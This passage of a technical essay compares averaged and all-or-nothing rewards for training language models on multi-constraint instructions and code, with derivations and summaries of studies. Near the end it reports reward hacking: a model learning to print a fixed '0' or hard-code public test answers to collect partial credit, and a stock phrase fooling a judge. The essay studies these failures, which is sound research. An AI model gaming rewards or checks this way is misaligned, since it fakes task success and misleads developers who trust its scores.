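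Reward hacking is a different problem, in which a model raises its score by doing something its developer didn't want, such as exploiting a gap in the checker. Neither A nor B does this. Liu and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a model that keeps improving an easy objective at the expense of a hard one, even when the hard one carries more weight. A summed reward allows this, but it happens because one requirement is easier to improve than another, and it would happen even if no two responses had the same score.

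"Reward ambiguity" also has an older meaning in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. For instance, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a section called "The reward ambiguity problem", and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats the ambiguity as a statistical problem, in which the data narrow down the possible reward functions but don't identify a single one. The problem now arises for language models too, as when *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reconstruct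 the rewards implicit in models trained on human preferences. In all this work the reward function is unknown and many candidates fit, whereas with averaged verdicts the developer knows the reward function and many responses get the same value from it.

### Do A and B deserve different credit?

The argument that ambiguity harms training assumes that different responses tie often enough to matter, that the tied responses deserve different credit, and that giving them equal credit teaches the model the wrong thing or slows its learning. If the argument is also meant to favour the all-or-nothing reward, that reward has to be less ambiguous than the average. The counts above support the first assumption, at least for instructions with a handful of equally weighted constraints, but the others are more doubtful.

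A tie is a fault only if it hides a difference that somebody cares about. If the building manager cares equally about all four constraints and wants as many of them met as possible, A and B are equally good notices and should get equal credit. If the phone number matters more than the bullet points, the developer can give it more weight. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would remove every tie by giving all sixteen patterns different scores. But if the manager cares equally about the constraints, the resulting ranking would be worse than the one from equal weights.

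Yazdani and colleagues' work supports a version of this objection for rubrics whose criteria all measure one underlying quality. They treat each criterion like a question in an exam. It has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. In the logistic version of the model, a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability $F(a_j(z-b_j))$, where $F(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Given the verdicts, and a bell-shaped prior on quality with variance $\tau^2$, the most probable quality solves

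$$\sum_j a_j v_j=\sum_j a_j F\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)+\frac{z}{\tau^2}.$$

The verdicts appear only on the left side, and the right side rises with $z$. If all the criteria discriminate equally well, the left side is proportional to the number of criteria met, so that number alone determines the ranking. Two responses that meet the same number of criteria tie, even if one meets harder criteria.

The result depends on the shape of $F$. Yazdani and colleagues prefer the cumulative Gaussian curve, under which meeting a harder criterion is stronger evidence of quality. With equal discriminations and the same difficulties, the Gaussian version gave different estimates to the two responses in 83.3% of the medical pairs that met equally many criteria, and in 39.3% of such science pairs. Those pairs must have met different criteria, because identical verdicts always get the same estimate. The logistic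 version separated none of the pairs. The two curves fitted the observed verdicts almost equally well, scoring 87.1 and 86.3 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The data therefore give little basis for choosing between the curves, even though the choice affects whether responses that met equally many criteria are judged to differ in quality.

The exam model also fits many instructions poorly, because requirements such as a word limit and a friendly tone don't measure the same thing. For those instructions, whether A and B deserve equal scores depends on what the user wants.

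Even if A and B deserve equal scores, they need different corrections. A should lose its bullet points and become friendlier, and B should become shorter and include the phone number. Averaging the verdicts loses this information. The objection shows that equal scores can be fair, but not that they are the best use of the verdicts.

### Noise or bias

Equal credit would do serious harm if it moved the model in the wrong direction on average. For the plain policy gradient, it doesn't. Let $p_i=\mathbb{E}[v_i]$ be the probability that the policy meets constraint $i$. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so

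$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{avg}}]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla p_i.$$

The exact gradient is the average of the directions that would improve each constraint separately. No constraint drops out because of ties.

In a toy version of the lift repair notice, suppose the policy makes four independent choices, one for each constraint, and meets each constraint half the time. Each choice has its own parameter, as in the one-parameter model of Bay and Yearick, so its direction is $+0.5$ if the response met the constraint and $-0.5$ if it didn't. With RLOO, A and B both have an advantage of −0.25. A's update makes the short length and the phone number less likely, by 0.125 each, and makes the friendly tone and the absence of bullet points more likely by the same amount. B's update does the reverse, so the two cancel.

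That leaves C and D, with advantages of about 0.08 and 0.42. Together they push the first three constraints up by 0.25 each and the tone by 0.17. The push on tone is weaker because C's credit reduces it, which is the loss Zhang and colleagues worry about, but the friendly tone still becomes more likely. Giving A and B equal credit did no harm here, but it left the information in their verdicts unused.

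*Factored Policy Gradients* (Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh, 2021) sets out the general theory for problems where the objective is a weighted sum of targets and each part of an action affects only some of them. The ordinary estimator multiplies the update for each part of the action by the whole sum, while the paper's estimator multiplies it only by the targets that part can affect. A target that a part can't affect adds noise to that part's update in any one sample, but the noise averages to zero, so both estimators are unbiased.

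In the toy model with $n$ constraints and the exact expected reward as the baseline, each response contributes $1/(4n)$ of useful signal to each choice. The other $n-1$ verdicts add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}/(4n)$, which is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times the signal, or three times for ten constraints. With ten constraints, averaging over eight responses reduces the noise to about the size of the signal, and reducing it to a third of the signal takes 81. If each choice got credit only for its own constraint, this noise would disappear. Real training also averages over many prompts, so a habit that recurs across them, such as overusing bullet points, gets many more samples than one group provides.

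Removing the noise can also remove real effects. Spooner and colleagues' estimator stays unbiased only if its map of which actions affect which parts of the score is correct. In a language model, each token can influence everything that follows. For example, a chatty opening helps the tone but also uses up some of the word limit, so a method that credits it only for tone would miss its effect on length.

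*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off in models that call software tools and then summarise the result for the user. In one example, a user asks where an order is. The model requests the order's history instead of its status, but the history happens to include the delivery time, so the summary is correct. In another, the model makes the right calls about a refund but misreads the policy in its summary. Adding the score for the calls to the score for the summary can reward the wrong call in the first case and penalise the right calls in the second.

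Zhan and colleagues prove that random variation in the summary's score adds variance to the updates of the tool-call tokens. They also prove that if a good summary outweighs a bad call, GRPO's update reinforces the call, which they describe as the wrong direction. This is consistent with the result about averages, because the proof holds the scores of both parts fixed and "wrong" means wrong by the tool score alone. The plain policy gradient, averaged over the summaries that might follow, reinforces a call according to the total reward it tends to lead to.

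The extra noise seems to hurt performance in practice. When Zhan and colleagues stopped applying the summary's score to the tool-call tokens, success on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, rose by 5.5 percentage points. They say the method reduces variance but adds some bias, because better tool calls do lead to better summaries.

All of this applies before normalisation. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows what that adds when the reward is a sum. For averaged verdicts, the variance under the square root is

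$$\operatorname{Var}(R_{\text{avg}})=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(v_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(v_i,v_j)\Big].$$

When responses that meet one constraint tend to meet the others, the positive covariances increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which shrinks the advantages. The advantages grow when meeting one constraint tends to mean missing another. As a side effect, GRPO gives extra weight to prompts whose constraints compete. The division scales every constraint's contribution equally within a group, so it mainly changes the balance between prompts. But the expected update is no longer exactly the gradient of the expected average.

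The division also inflates small differences between averages. When Liu and colleagues dropped it in their tool-calling experiment, the model improved as much on correctness as it did with the division, but it failed to learn the required format.

### The all-or-nothing reward is more ambiguous

The all-or-nothing reward gives the same score to far more patterns than the average does, so ambiguity can't be a reason to prefer it. Every pattern except one gets 0, which means $2^n-1$ patterns share that score. The table compares the largest number of patterns that share a score under each reward.

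| Constraints | Possible patterns | Most patterns on one average | Patterns with an all-or-nothing reward of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 | 1,048,575 |

The all-or-nothing reward is 1 exactly when the average is 1, so any two responses with different all-or-nothing rewards must have different averages. The average also distinguishes C from A and B, which the all-or-nothing reward does not.

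Papers nevertheless tend to call the all-or-nothing reward sparse and the averaged one ambiguous. This makes some sense, because an average can score a worse failure above a better one, while the all-or-nothing reward gives every failure the same score. Zhang and colleagues' worry about neglected constraints is therefore a stronger objection to averaging than tied scores are.

### When the goal is full success

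If the developer wants as many constraints met as possible, ambiguity slows learning because the credit for each constraint includes noise from the others. More samples reduce that noise. If only a full success is useful, as with a program that must pass every test, more samples aren't enough because the average is the wrong objective.

Suppose an instruction has ten constraints. One policy always meets the same nine and misses the tenth, so it averages 0.9 but never fully succeeds. Another meets all ten half the time and only six the rest of the time, so it averages 0.8 and fully succeeds on half its attempts. Training on the average favours the first policy, even with exact gradients and a perfect judge. How often real responses force this choice is an empirical question that depends on whether failures with higher averages tend to be closer to full success.

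## The two rewards compared by calculation

One plan is to train a weak model on the average and switch to the all-or-nothing reward once the model succeeds often enough. A simple probability model can be used to find the success rate above which the all-or-nothing reward gives a stronger training signal than the average. Such a point exists under RLOO, but not under GRPO if all the constraints are equally hard.

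Suppose a policy meets constraint $i$ with probability $q_i$, independently of the others, and training can raise each $q_i$ separately. The chance of full success is then $P=\prod_i q_i$, and the expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{all}}]=P,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{avg}}]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i.$$

The model is only an illustration, and the figures below are calculations from it unless a source is named.

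### Before normalisation

The derivative of each expected reward with respect to $q_i$ is the gain from meeting constraint $i$ slightly more often:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{all}}]}{\partial q_i}=\prod_{j\neq i}q_j=\frac{P}{q_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{avg}}]}{\partial q_i}=\frac{1}{n}.$$

Under the all-or-nothing reward, progress on one constraint raises the reward only when the response meets all the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards, derives the same product for criteria that a response must meet as a group. Under averaging, progress on one constraint raises the reward by the same amount whether or not the response meets the others.

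With ten constraints, the derivative for the average reward is always 0.1. The all-or-nothing derivative is $0.5^9\approx0.002$ when every $q_i$ is 0.5, and 0.63 when every $q_i$ is 0.95. If every $q_i$ has the same value $q$, the two derivatives are equal when $q^{n-1}=1/n$, which gives $q\approx0.77$ for ten constraints. At that point the policy satisfies all ten only about 8% of the time, so the all-or-nothing derivative becomes the larger one long before full success is common. The crossover is at 0.67 for five constraints and 0.85 for twenty.

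These derivatives describe RLOO, whose average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. They also apply to training recipes that drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, such as the one Zhu and colleagues used for fixing software bugs.

Razin and colleagues showed that the size of a prompt's gradient matters most in comparison with the gradients of other prompts in the same batch. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a prompt with ten constraints at $q=0.95$ has a derivative about 320 times as large as one with ten constraints at $q=0.5$. Under averaging, the two prompts have the same derivative.

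### After dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with a 0-or-1 reward, this changes the gradient from $\nabla P$ to $\nabla P/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, in the idealised case where the group's mean and standard deviation equal the policy's true values. The new gradient is that of $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$, which increases with $P$, so the goal on a single prompt is unchanged.

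The averaged reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$ when every constraint has the same $q$. Dividing each derivative by its own standard deviation gives

$$\text{all-or-nothing: }\frac{1}{q}\sqrt{\frac{P}{1-P}},\qquad \text{average: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{nq(1-q)}}.$$

The table gives the values for ten constraints.

| $q$ | Chance of full success | All-or-nothing, before | Average, before | All-or-nothing, after | Average, after |
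|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.63 | 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.91 | 0.1 | 3.11 | 3.18 |

After the division, the all-or-nothing figure is always the smaller one. To see why, take the ratio of the two expressions, square it, and use $1-q^n=(1-q)(1+q+\dots+q^{n-1})$:

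$$\left(\frac{\text{all-or-nothing}}{\text{average}}\right)^2=\frac{n\,q^{n-1}}{1+q+q^2+\dots+q^{n-1}}.$$

The denominator has $n$ terms, each at least $q^{n-1}$, so the ratio never exceeds 1. For two or more constraints, it equals 1 only at $q=1$. If GRPO works better with all-or-nothing scores late in training, a larger gradient can't be the reason, at least when the constraints are equally hard.

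The all-or-nothing reward does worse in small groups than the formula implies. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the idealised advantage of a success as $\sqrt{(1-P)/P}$, which is about 32 when $P$ is 1 in 1,024, but a lone success in a group of eight gets about 2.5. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at a 5% success rate, a group of eight gives on average 54% of the gradient that a very large group would. At 1 in 1,024, their formula gives about 8%. The averaged reward at $q=0.5$ loses only about a tenth of the gradient.

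This correction is relevant to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, which found that the averaged reward's early lead was smaller under RLOO than under GRPO. The paper tentatively attributes the difference to GRPO's normalisation, and the model supports that explanation. With ten constraints at $q=0.7$ and groups of 16, the size used in those experiments, dividing by the standard deviation makes the average update about 6.6 times larger for the averaged reward but only 3.5 times larger for the all-or-nothing reward.

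### Constraints that the policy seldom meets

The gradients of the two rewards also differ in direction, even after normalisation. The all-or-nothing derivative is $P/q_i$, and $P$ is the same for every constraint in a prompt, so each constraint's weight is proportional to $1/q_i$. The constraints that the policy meets least often therefore get the most weight, whereas averaging weights all constraints equally.

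Suppose the policy meets nine constraints 95% of the time and the tenth 50% of the time. The all-or-nothing derivative is 0.63 for the hard constraint and 0.33 for each easy one, compared with 0.1 for each constraint under averaging. After the idealised division, the all-or-nothing figures are 1.36 for the hard constraint and 0.71 for each easy one, and the averaging figure is 1.21. The proof above assumed equal probabilities. With these unequal probabilities, the all-or-nothing reward gives the larger figure for the constraint that most limits full success.

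How easily training can move each $q_i$ also matters. In Bay and Yearick's one-parameter model, a probability near 0 or 1 moves slowly because its derivative with respect to the parameter is $q_i(1-q_i)$. This factor is the same under both rewards, so the all-or-nothing reward still favours hard constraints more than averaging does, in proportion to $1/q_i$.

The difference matters most when improving on one constraint means doing worse on another. Suppose a change in the policy's style raises the chance of meeting one easy constraint from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowers the chance of meeting the hard one from 0.50 to 0.47. The expected average rises from 0.905 to 0.906, but the chance of full success falls from 31.5% to 30.9%. Training on the average would therefore reinforce a change that the all-or-nothing reward would discourage. Many such changes could leave a model with a high average and a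 weakness on one constraint that prevents full success. This is one possible explanation for a late advantage of all-or-nothing scores under GRPO.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a similar argument about medical advice. When the reward is a sum over criteria, a correct decision about how urgent a case is may earn the same credit as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier for a model to produce. The paper tested this incentive without training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Edits that named a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. The same edits lowered the reward by 0.3 when the criteria were grouped and all those in a group had to hold.

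However, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 under grouping. The derivative suggests that this is because an answer that already fails another criterion in the group loses no more points when the key recommendation is deleted. Multiplying verdicts protects a hard constraint only when the policy often meets the other criteria in the group.

### Errors by the judge

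The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that a judge gets each of ten verdicts wrong 5% of the time, independently and whether or not the constraint is met. A response that meets all ten constraints gets a perfect score only if the judge makes no mistakes, which has probability $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$. A response that meets nine gets a perfect score if the judge errs only on the tenth, which has probability $0.95^9\times0.05\approx3\%$.

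Under the averaged reward, the perfect response has a mean score of 0.95 and the nine-of-ten response has a mean of 0.86, each with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The gap between them shrinks only from 0.10 to 0.09, but the standard deviation is nearly as large as the gap. The table shows how often each reward ranks the two responses correctly.

| Reward | Perfect response scores higher | Tie | Perfect response scores lower |
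|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Average | 70% | 23% | 7% |

The average ranks the pair correctly more often but also reverses it more often. The all-or-nothing reward mostly fails by giving both responses 0.

Judge errors also move the crossover before normalisation, from 0.77 to 0.80 for ten constraints. They reduce the average's derivative by 10% at every $q$. The all-or-nothing derivative falls by about 10% at $q=0.5$ and by 42% at $q=0.95$, because a strong policy meets more constraints that the judge can wrongly mark as failed. For a weaker policy with $q=0.7$, about one in five responses with a perfect score has missed a constraint.

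An error rate of 5% is close to the best that current judges achieve on long outputs. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared judges' verdicts with human labels, averaging accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The highest scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding agents' work. If each verdict were right 89.4% of the time, a response that met all ten of its constraints would get a perfect score about a third of the time.

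For ordinary instruction following, *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the best judges scored about 90% on an easier set of verdicts. On a harder set, o3 scored 85% and GPT-4o 56%. Both sets consist of cases on which judges had disagreed, so typical error rates should be lower. Random variation in a single judge is smaller still. If the 1.27% disagreement that Yazdani and colleagues measured were the only source of error, a perfect response would pass all ten checks 88% of the time.

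Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a way to estimate what such errors do to training. If errors depend only on whether a response is really correct, they multiply the learning signal by

$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}.$$

This is exact for RLOO, but GRPO's division adds another factor. Under the all-or-nothing reward, $J$ is about $1-0.03-0.40=0.57$ for the choice between the perfect response and the nine-of-ten response, compared with 0.9 for each verdict in the average.

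Training can still work with a lower $J$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that noise mostly slows learning as long as $J$ is above zero, and that false positives often do more damage than false negatives. Multiplying noisy verdicts produces mainly false negatives. In tests with different rates of injected errors, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak unit-test reward of 0.891 with 40% false negatives and 5% false positives, compared with 0.892 with 5% of each. Each setting was run with only one random seed, so small differences between settings mean little.

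Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more serious. Gupta and Joshi found that such errors can make training stall or collapse. Suppose a stock phrase makes the judge pass one of ten constraints. Under averaging, the phrase adds 0.1 to the reward of any response that would otherwise fail that constraint. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it raises the reward of these responses only if they pass the other nine constraints. The average gain on these responses is therefore only 0.002 at $q=0.5$, but 0.63 at $q=0.95$, well above the 0.1 under averaging.

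### Correlated constraints, conflicts and shared parameters

Independence can be a good approximation if the probabilities are measured with all the instructions present. Harada and colleagues predicted how often models would follow ten instructions at once by multiplying the success rates for the individual instructions. The average error was 0.02 when they measured those rates with all ten instructions present, and 0.34 when they measured them one instruction at a time. They excluded conflicting instructions and checked responses with simple rules.

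Unit tests of one program are less likely to be independent, since a single bug can make several fail. If ten constraints come in five pairs that always agree, they behave like five constraints, and the crossover before normalisation falls from 0.77 to 0.67. If all ten always agree, the two rewards are identical. Stating a requirement twice in a rubric also doubles its weight in the average, but doesn't change the product. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) argues for accounting for correlations between criteria when combining them.

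When constraints conflict, the comparison can reverse at any level of skill. If two constraints are incompatible, no response can satisfy both, so the all-or-nothing reward provides no gradient. The average still rewards progress on the other constraints.

The model also assumes that training can raise each $q_i$ separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every constraint. Sharing parameters can help, as when learning to count words makes the language model better at meeting several length limits. It can also make updates interfere with each other. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, updates from partly correct programs in the same group often pushed the probability of a correct program in opposite directions.

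## When a higher average is not closer to full success

Giving partial credit assumes that a response that meets more constraints is closer to meeting all of them. This was true by construction in the previous section's probability model, where each constraint had its own probability and raising any one of them raised the chance of full success. It need not be true of real responses. Programs are the clearest exception, because the choice of algorithm can decide the outcome of many unit tests. A program with the right algorithm may fail nearly all its tests because of one wrong index, yet be closer to full success than a program that passes most of them but uses the wrong algorithm and needs rewriting from scratch.

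Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, raised the problem for game-playing agents that earn extra reward for following written instructions. They proved that, for one family of training algorithms, the agent moves towards successful behaviour faster when the gap between the reward for success and the reward for a partial match is larger. Averaging verdicts narrows that gap, because a near miss earns almost as much as a full success. But the proof assumes that partial matches never lead to full successes. If they do, rewarding them may be worth the narrower gap.

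### Training on the share of tests passed

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compared the two rewards on Python problems from programming competitions and interview practice, with 3,521 problems for training and 403 for testing. The three models were a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs), Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run made 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 responses per problem, or about 14 passes through the training problems. The two runs in each pair differed only in their reward. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and they used each batch of responses for only one update.

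The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt (pass@1) and with 16 attempts (pass@16).

| Model and method | pass@1, averaged | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@16, averaged | pass@16, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, GRPO | 40.9 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek distillation, RLOO | 40.8 | 41.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 44.2 | 46.4 | 56.8 | 59.1 |
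| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.8 | 22.9 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

On pass@1, three of the four pairs are practically tied, and Qwen3-4B scored 2.2 points lower with the averaged reward. On pass@16, scores were 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with the averaged reward in every pair. This pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence, because the paper reports no repeat runs and all four pairs share the same test problems. With the DeepSeek distillation and GRPO, 15 test problems were solvable only after all-or-nothing training and 8 only after averaged training. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

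With the DeepSeek distillation and GRPO, the averaged reward gave clearly better results early in training, but this advantage later faded. Partial credit therefore sped up early progress but did not raise final performance.

The two runs also ended up solving nearly the same problems. A training problem counts as solved here if at least one sampled program passed every test. Both runs solved 2,650 problems and neither solved 774, so their results matched on 97% of the problems. Each run solved only about fifty that the other did not. If partial credit made hard problems easier to learn, the averaged run should have solved many more that the all-or-nothing run missed.

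However, sparsity was fairly mild in this experiment. Each run solved about 77% of its training problems, so all-or-nothing scores must have given a gradient on most of them at some point. The result is weak evidence about models that almost never succeed, where averaging could help most.

The study also tested two variations on the averaged reward, again with the DeepSeek distillation and GRPO. One gave more weight to harder tests, where difficulty was measured by how often programs from three models, including the DeepSeek distillation, passed each test. The model trained with this reward scored 40.4 on pass@1 and 55.3 on pass@16, no better than with equal weights. This reward imitates one that Xiaomi used for its MiMo model, but it may not match the original because Xiaomi has not published all the details.

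The other variation, the plan that opened the previous section, used the averaged reward for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6 and 57.8, almost the same as all-or-nothing training alone. The warm-up on partial credit therefore made no lasting difference here, although a similar warm-up has succeeded on a synthetic task. Since pass@16 did not drop in this run, the small drop in the fully averaged run may come from the later part of training. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which averaging lets a policy neglect a hard constraint at that stage, but one run is not enough to establish it.

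### One small update, and a correct program

The study found that the averaged reward was denser in practice, so a lack of density does not explain these results. If the tests for a problem had nearly always agreed, the average would have been close to 0 or 1 and added little. But among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of the responses in them scored strictly between 0 and 1. The averaged reward gave plenty of gradients, so the next thing to check was their direction.

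To find out, the researchers measured whether an update on failed programs makes a correct program more likely:

1. They took an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with the averaged reward and sampled 16 programs for each problem. They kept only problems on which no program passed every test.
2. They had DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, write solutions to these problems, and kept a problem only if one of the solutions passed every test. This left 392 problems, each with a correct reference program $y^*$.
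3. They recorded the log-probability that the checkpoint assigned to $y^*$.
4. They made one small update on the 16 failed programs, using their GRPO advantages: $\theta'=\theta+\eta\sum_i A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. They measured the log-probability of $y^*$ again and took the difference, $\Delta=\log\pi_{\theta'}(y^*\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$.

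The update does not use the reference program, so a positive $\Delta$ means that learning from the failures moved the model towards a correct solution. Across the 392 problems, $\Delta$ clustered tightly around zero. With the all-or-nothing reward, $\Delta$ would have been exactly zero because every program failed. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the reference to the group and gave it a reward of 1, $\Delta$ became noticeably more positive under either reward.

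A first-order approximation shows what a value near zero implies. Write $k_i$ for the dot product of two directions, the one that makes program $i$ more probable and the one that makes the reference more probable:

$$k_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x).$$

A large $k_i$ means that reinforcing program $i$ also helps the reference. For a small step, $\Delta\approx\eta\sum_i A_ik_i$. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so subtracting the group's mean $\bar k$ changes nothing:

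$$\Delta\approx\eta\sum_i A_i\,(k_i-\bar k).$$

This is proportional to the covariance between a program's advantage and its $k_i$. If $\Delta$ is near zero, either programs that passed more tests were no more useful for reaching the reference than programs that passed fewer, or all the programs were about equally useful. In both cases, the share of tests passed was a poor guide to which failures to reinforce.

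The probe tracks only one correct program, written by a different model. Most problems have many correct solutions, so an update could make another one more likely without changing $\Delta$. The comparison with an added solution also favors that solution, because it is a rewritten copy of the reference and is bound to have a large $k_i$. A correct program written by the policy itself might have raised the reference's probability less.

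The near-zero result is also hard to reconcile with the averaged reward's early lead. The probe used an early checkpoint, from when averaging was ahead, yet it found almost no progress. The lead probably came from something the probe doesn't measure. The model might learn faster from groups with a full success when the failures in them also get graded scores, or it might learn general habits from partial credit, such as reading the input correctly, that help on other problems. The probe can explain why averaging brought no lasting gain, but not why it would do harm, because a near-zero update is no worse than the zero update of the all-or-nothing reward.

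### Wrong programs with high scores

The researchers then repeated the update with one failed program at a time, on 20 problems. Within many groups, some programs raised the probability of the reference and others lowered it, which the researchers describe as conflict that cancels out progress. These opposite effects can occur even when the reward ranks the programs perfectly, because every GRPO group with unequal rewards contains negative advantages. If reinforcing any program in the group would raise the reference's probability a little, each program with a negative advantage lowers it. The opposite effects are a problem only if the negative advantages go to the wrong programs.

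To identify which failures were close to a solution, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference solution and explain why it failed. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small repair would probably fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or on fitting the tests, or was too slow.

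Of the 392 problems, 318 had both harmful and helpful programs in the group. On 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. On 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

One problem is to compute, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each cell's value. This produces enormous integers, and the program ran out of time after passing 84% of the tests. The brute-force program still got a larger advantage than a program that was closer to the correct method but contained a logical error. No small repair would fix the brute-force program. Taking remainders along the way would keep the numbers small, but the division would then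 fail, because many numbers have no inverse modulo 12345. A fast solution has to avoid dividing, for example by combining running products from both ends of the grid.

The misranking figure also means that on the other 202 problems, the best helpful program scored at least as well as the best harmful one, so the share of tests passed is a weak guide but not a consistently misleading one. The conflict figure sounds worse than it is, because a group of 16 programs shows a conflict if just one helpful program scores below the group's mean and one harmful program scores above it. If a group had eight helpful and eight harmful programs, and the reward put each on the correct side of the mean 80% of the time, independently, the group would still show a conflict 69% of the time.

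Both figures also depend on labels from DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the references too and was given each program's pass rate. The researchers therefore repeated the labelling with other prompts, one of which hid the pass rate, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The misranking figure stayed between 29% and 37%. The conflict figure fell to between 21% and 27% with GPT-5.4, and to 22% with DeepSeek-R1 under a stricter prompt, so 57.4% is at the top of its range. With either judge, a program that uses a different algorithm counts as harmful even if that algorithm could also lead to a correct solution.

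The brute-force program scored higher than the nearly correct one, so the problem in these cases is wrongly ordered scores, not ambiguity in the narrow sense of tied scores. The choice of tests is partly responsible, because a suite with more large grids would have given the brute-force program a lower score. But averaging makes the reward depend much more on that choice, because the suite must contain a suitable proportion of tests that expose wrong programs, whereas one such test is enough under an all-or-nothing reward.

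### Credit for running without errors

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, describe a cruder form of partial credit that went wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B on competition problems to write programs in Lua, a language with little training data, using 32 responses per group. Their standard reward was all-or-nothing, but in two extra runs they also gave 0.2 to any program that finished without an error but produced wrong output.

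The model learned to collect the 0.2 partial credit, often by announcing a "draft" answer and writing a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On 105 held-out problems from the same source as the training data, the two runs with partial credit had full-success rates of 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the standard reward. On a second benchmark, the rates were 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. This smaller gap is less certain, because two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

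A short calculation shows why printing "0" pays. Let $p$ be the chance that a genuine attempt passes every test, and $c$ the chance that it earns nothing because it crashes or runs out of time. A genuine attempt then earns $p+0.2(1-p-c)$ on average, while the fixed string earns 0.2 every time, leaving aside the odd problem whose answer really is 0. The fixed string earns more whenever

$$p<\frac{c}{4}.$$

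If genuine attempts crash 40% of the time, printing "0" earns more on every problem that the model solves less than 10% of the time. A better estimate of the gradient would only make the model learn faster to print "0" on these problems, because doing so has the higher expected reward.

A smaller bonus would not have fixed this under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which inflates small differences. In a group without a full success, a bonus of 0.02 would give practically the same advantages as one of 0.2. The bonus is small by comparison only when the group contains a full success, which is rare on hard problems.

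Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples shown in the prompt. The model learned to write the answers to those examples into its programs.

Both failures come from a poor choice of criteria. Running without an error is a by-product of solving the problem, but a program can also do so without attempting the problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against averaging the results of hidden tests. Under that scheme, a program that prints "0" gets credit only for the tests whose correct output is 0.

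### Rubrics that reward additions

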